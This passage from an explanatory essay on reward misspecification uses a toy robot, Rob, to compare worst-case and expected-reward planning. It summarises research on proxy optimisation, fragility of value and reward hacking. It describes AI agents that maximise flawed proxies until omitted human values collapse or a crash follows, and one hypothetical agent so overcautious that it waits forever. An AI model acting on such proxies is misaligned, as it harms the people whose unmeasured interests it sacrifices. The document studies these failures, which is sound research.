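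Under the per-step rule, Rob would cross up to 125 dirt cells to avoid them. A total of −125 requires nearly every terrain to be close to its worst. Under Rob's prior, the chance of a total that low is less than one in 10³⁵.

The whole-path rule has the opposite weakness. Its penalty per cell falls from 5 for a single new terrain to 1 for 25 and 0.5 for 100, because good and bad surprises largely cancel out when the weights are independent. Rob would therefore rather cross 100 strange terrains than 100 cells of dirt. But if unfamiliar terrains average −2 each, the 100 cells will total about −200, four times the loss in his worst case. His worst case is too mild because an error in the prior's mean grows in proportion to the number of terrains, while the spread grows only with its square root.

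Correlating the weights in the prior would make Rob more cautious under the whole-path rule. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of weights, the standard deviation for 100 terrains rises from 20 to 142, and the worst case falls to about −356. But the training maps give Rob no evidence about this correlation either.

### When Rob always falls back

Suppose Rob has a familiar option that is worth 0 under every sample, such as waiting on dirt. He chooses another plan only if its known benefit exceeds its worst-case loss. With a known benefit of 50, he accepts up to 99 new terrains under the whole-path rule but only 9 under the per-step rule. Under the per-step rule, he would therefore wait forever in a home where every useful plan involves at least ten unfamiliar things.

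The fallback may also be unfamiliar. If Rob uses his start state as the reference point, he assigns it a value of 0 whatever it contains. Suppose he starts in a cell with 25 unfamiliar features, next to an ordinary dirt cell. Moving to the dirt is worth −1 minus the sum of the 25 weights, which is about −26 in the worst case, so he stays. With the same evidence but no reference point, the worst-case scores would be about −25 for the start cell and −1 for the dirt, so he would leave.

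Using the training feature counts as the reference point avoids this problem, because by definition they contain no unseen features. But Rob can repeat his training behaviour only if the new world has a path like the old one.

If every option includes unfamiliar features, the choice can depend on the prior. Suppose route A touches 25 new terrains, and route B touches 4 but crosses 20 more cells of dirt. With a standard deviation of 2 for each weight, the whole-path rule scores A at −25 and B at −30, so Rob takes A. With a standard deviation of 3, the scores are about −38 and −35, so he takes B. If the familiar parts of the two routes were equal, the evidence from training would not affect the choice.

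### Choosing among more plans

A more capable agent can find and carry out more plans, including ones that lead further from anything in its training environment. This also makes its worst-case estimates less reliable.

Suppose Rob compares 1,000 plans that earn the same reward on familiar terrain, each crossing its own set of 25 new terrains. For a typical plan, the lowest of 100 samples is about −25. Rob picks the plan whose lowest sample is highest, at about −15. That plan's samples happened to include no very bad ones, but it is no safer than the others. The chance that its true total is below its lowest sample is about 7%, compared with 1% for a plan picked at random. With a million plans, the highest lowest sample is about −11, and the chance that the true total is below it is about 13%. To stay equally cautious, Rob would need to draw more samples as the number of plans increased.

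### Proxies that leave things out

An expected-reward planner with a zero-mean prior, by contrast, gets more ways to gain familiar rewards at the expense of features it values at zero as its options increase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove under what conditions such trades eventually do harm.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. A resource constraint prevents all of them from rising together, and each has a lower bound. The robot's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

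They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were above that bound, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a better score.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The person's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below 0 and all four start at 5, utility starts at 20. The system ends with the two proxy attributes at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

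However, the final state need not be worse than the start. If all four attributes had started at 3, utility would have risen from 12 to 14.1. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. One is compactness, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. The other is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level.

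Neth objects to both conditions in *Against Proxy Optimization*, because the lower bounds may be high enough to prevent serious harm and compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, proxy optimisation eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. In the recommendation example, utility can be at most 17.3 when well-being is 0, so the condition holds for a starting utility of 20 but not for one of 12.

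Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences to future work, but their model suggests when it would help. If Rob's prior for each omitted attribute has a mean of 0, his expected reward leaves out those attributes. It is then the kind of proxy the theorem covers, so uncertainty alone does not protect him. Worst-case planning with the start state as reference point could protect him, because it would penalize raising or lowering an omitted attribute.

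This resembles one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies, in which the robot must keep every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is suitable, any gain in the proxy score is then a real gain. In another remedy, the person keeps updating the proxy, and combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that the combination requires someone to measure every attribute and how much it matters, but the proxy was used because these were hard to measure. Updates alone are not enough either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that if nothing limits how the robot pursues its proxy, a person who plans for its worst possible behaviour should switch it off immediately, even if they could update the proxy at regular intervals.

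### One wrong value among many

A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate an agent's values must be to rule out disaster as its power to optimise grows.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which can be in four combinations. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that makes each state more probable according to e^(k × value), where k is its power. If the four states start out equally probable, the effect of k is as follows:

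| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | under 0.0001 |

They prove that if the number of states is finite, people value some states more than others and no state is perfect, a single wrong value is enough to allow a disaster of this kind. Twenty on/off switches have about a million combinations, so an agent could value 99.9999% of them correctly and still bring about the worst one. The proof shows that such value functions exist, but not how often training would produce one.

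Uncertainty helps the agent avoid the crash. If it gives equal probability to its own values and the human ones, the crash has an expected value of 0.5, so it chooses the state worth 0.9. It does not need to plan for the worst case. This works only if the agent considers the human values possible and is no more than 90% sure of the wrong ones.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from March 2026, measures the problem in bits of information. The designer fixes the proxy, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises the proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them.

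The paper defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is the performance of a robot that acts without any information, which will probably fall over and be useless but mostly harmless. The lower level is the performance of a very capable robot that pursues a random objective, which may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

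To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D(V ‖ ε)

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. V is the safety threshold, and ε reflects how well an agent does when it pursues an unrelated objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. The factor 1/p arises because the best outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must also rank many alternatives correctly.

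With V at 0.5, ε at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of them. The conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

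It also depends on rewards being independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but still allows no learning from one group to another. Lavaland's linear rewards are far from independent. With 25 features and 10 bits per weight, Alice could specify the reward of every possible path in 250 bits. But if all 25 features are unseen, her proxy gives Rob none of those bits.

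The bound still applies when Rob is uncertain about the reward, if he forms his beliefs once and then acts on them. The proof begins with a proxy that already equals the expected true reward given the designer's information, which is what an expected-reward planner uses. Scoring each outcome by its lowest sampled reward also gives a fixed function of outcomes, so the bound applies there too. The bound does not apply to a fallback defined by Rob's actions, such as staying still, or to an agent that keeps asking questions. The paper proposes continued learning as a possible remedy but does not analyse it.

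Another remedy is to limit how much the agent optimises. The paper proves that, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy and some limit on optimisation will do better than acting without information. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right limit.

### Guarding against every correlated reward

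*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, from April 2026, puts worst-case planning into practice without a prior over weights. The agent has a proxy and a reference policy, such as an existing way of doing the task. It considers every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and it maximises

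r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 and the proxy's standard deviation is 1. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. If the true reward is in the set, the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy by at least this quantity, in standard deviations of the true reward.

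The guarantee requires the new policy to visit only states that the reference policy also visits. Suppose the new policy spends 20% of its time in a state and P is 0. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time there, the square root of χ² is about 1.9. If it spends 0.01%, the square root is about 20. If it never goes there, there is no limit, because the correlation does not constrain the reward of a state the reference policy never visits.

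Under this rule, Rob avoids lava however long the detour, because no prior sets a reasonable limit. If every plan includes some new state, every plan has an unlimited worst case, and the rule cannot rank them.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response. In general, the method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that also penalised departures from the reference policy. But the scores excluded runs that entered unvisited states, and the paper reported separately how often this happened. The scores therefore measure only how well the method protects against errors about familiar states.

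A second version considers only rewards that are linear in the known features, which makes the worst case more realistic. In another test, the true reward included features that the proxy had left out, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. The general version lost little performance, but the linear version did worse because narrowing the set of possible rewards had removed some of the protection against omitted features.

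### What a capable agent would know

In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. He values assistance games mainly as a way to analyse how communication about goals can fail. He said that building them into current systems "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own", where x-risk means existential risk, such as human extinction.

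His reason was that the Bayesian inference available in 2021 could not track the right uncertainty in a system capable enough to pose such a threat. He did expect benefits for nearer-term systems, and thought the analysis showed what research should focus on, especially measuring uncertainty about what people want.

Defenders of value learning, the broader approach in which an agent infers what people want, are more optimistic. They argue that a capable agent would know that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so large unfamiliar changes are probably bad. It would also know that when it compares many plans, it often overestimates the value of the one that looks best, and it would investigate or ask before acting.

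Some of this knowledge is well supported. An agent can learn from reading that lava burns people, and most household hazards are similarly well documented. But the agent must also care about these facts to act on them. An agent that takes its proxy literally could know exactly how Alice would feel about the lava and still drive through it. An agent that infers her wishes can use the facts, but it still needs assumptions about how her behaviour reflects what she wants.

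The evidence is much weaker for states that nobody has encountered. Suppose Rob initially considered every rate of danger equally likely and has since met 100 unfamiliar things, all harmless. The chance that the next one is dangerous is about 1%, but the chance that at least one of the next 25 is dangerous is about 20%.

Even these figures hold only if the next 25 things resemble the first 100. A more capable agent can create situations that no earlier agent or person could have produced, and a record of harmless gravel and rugs gives little evidence about such situations. Asking Alice may not resolve the uncertainty, since she has no experience of them either.
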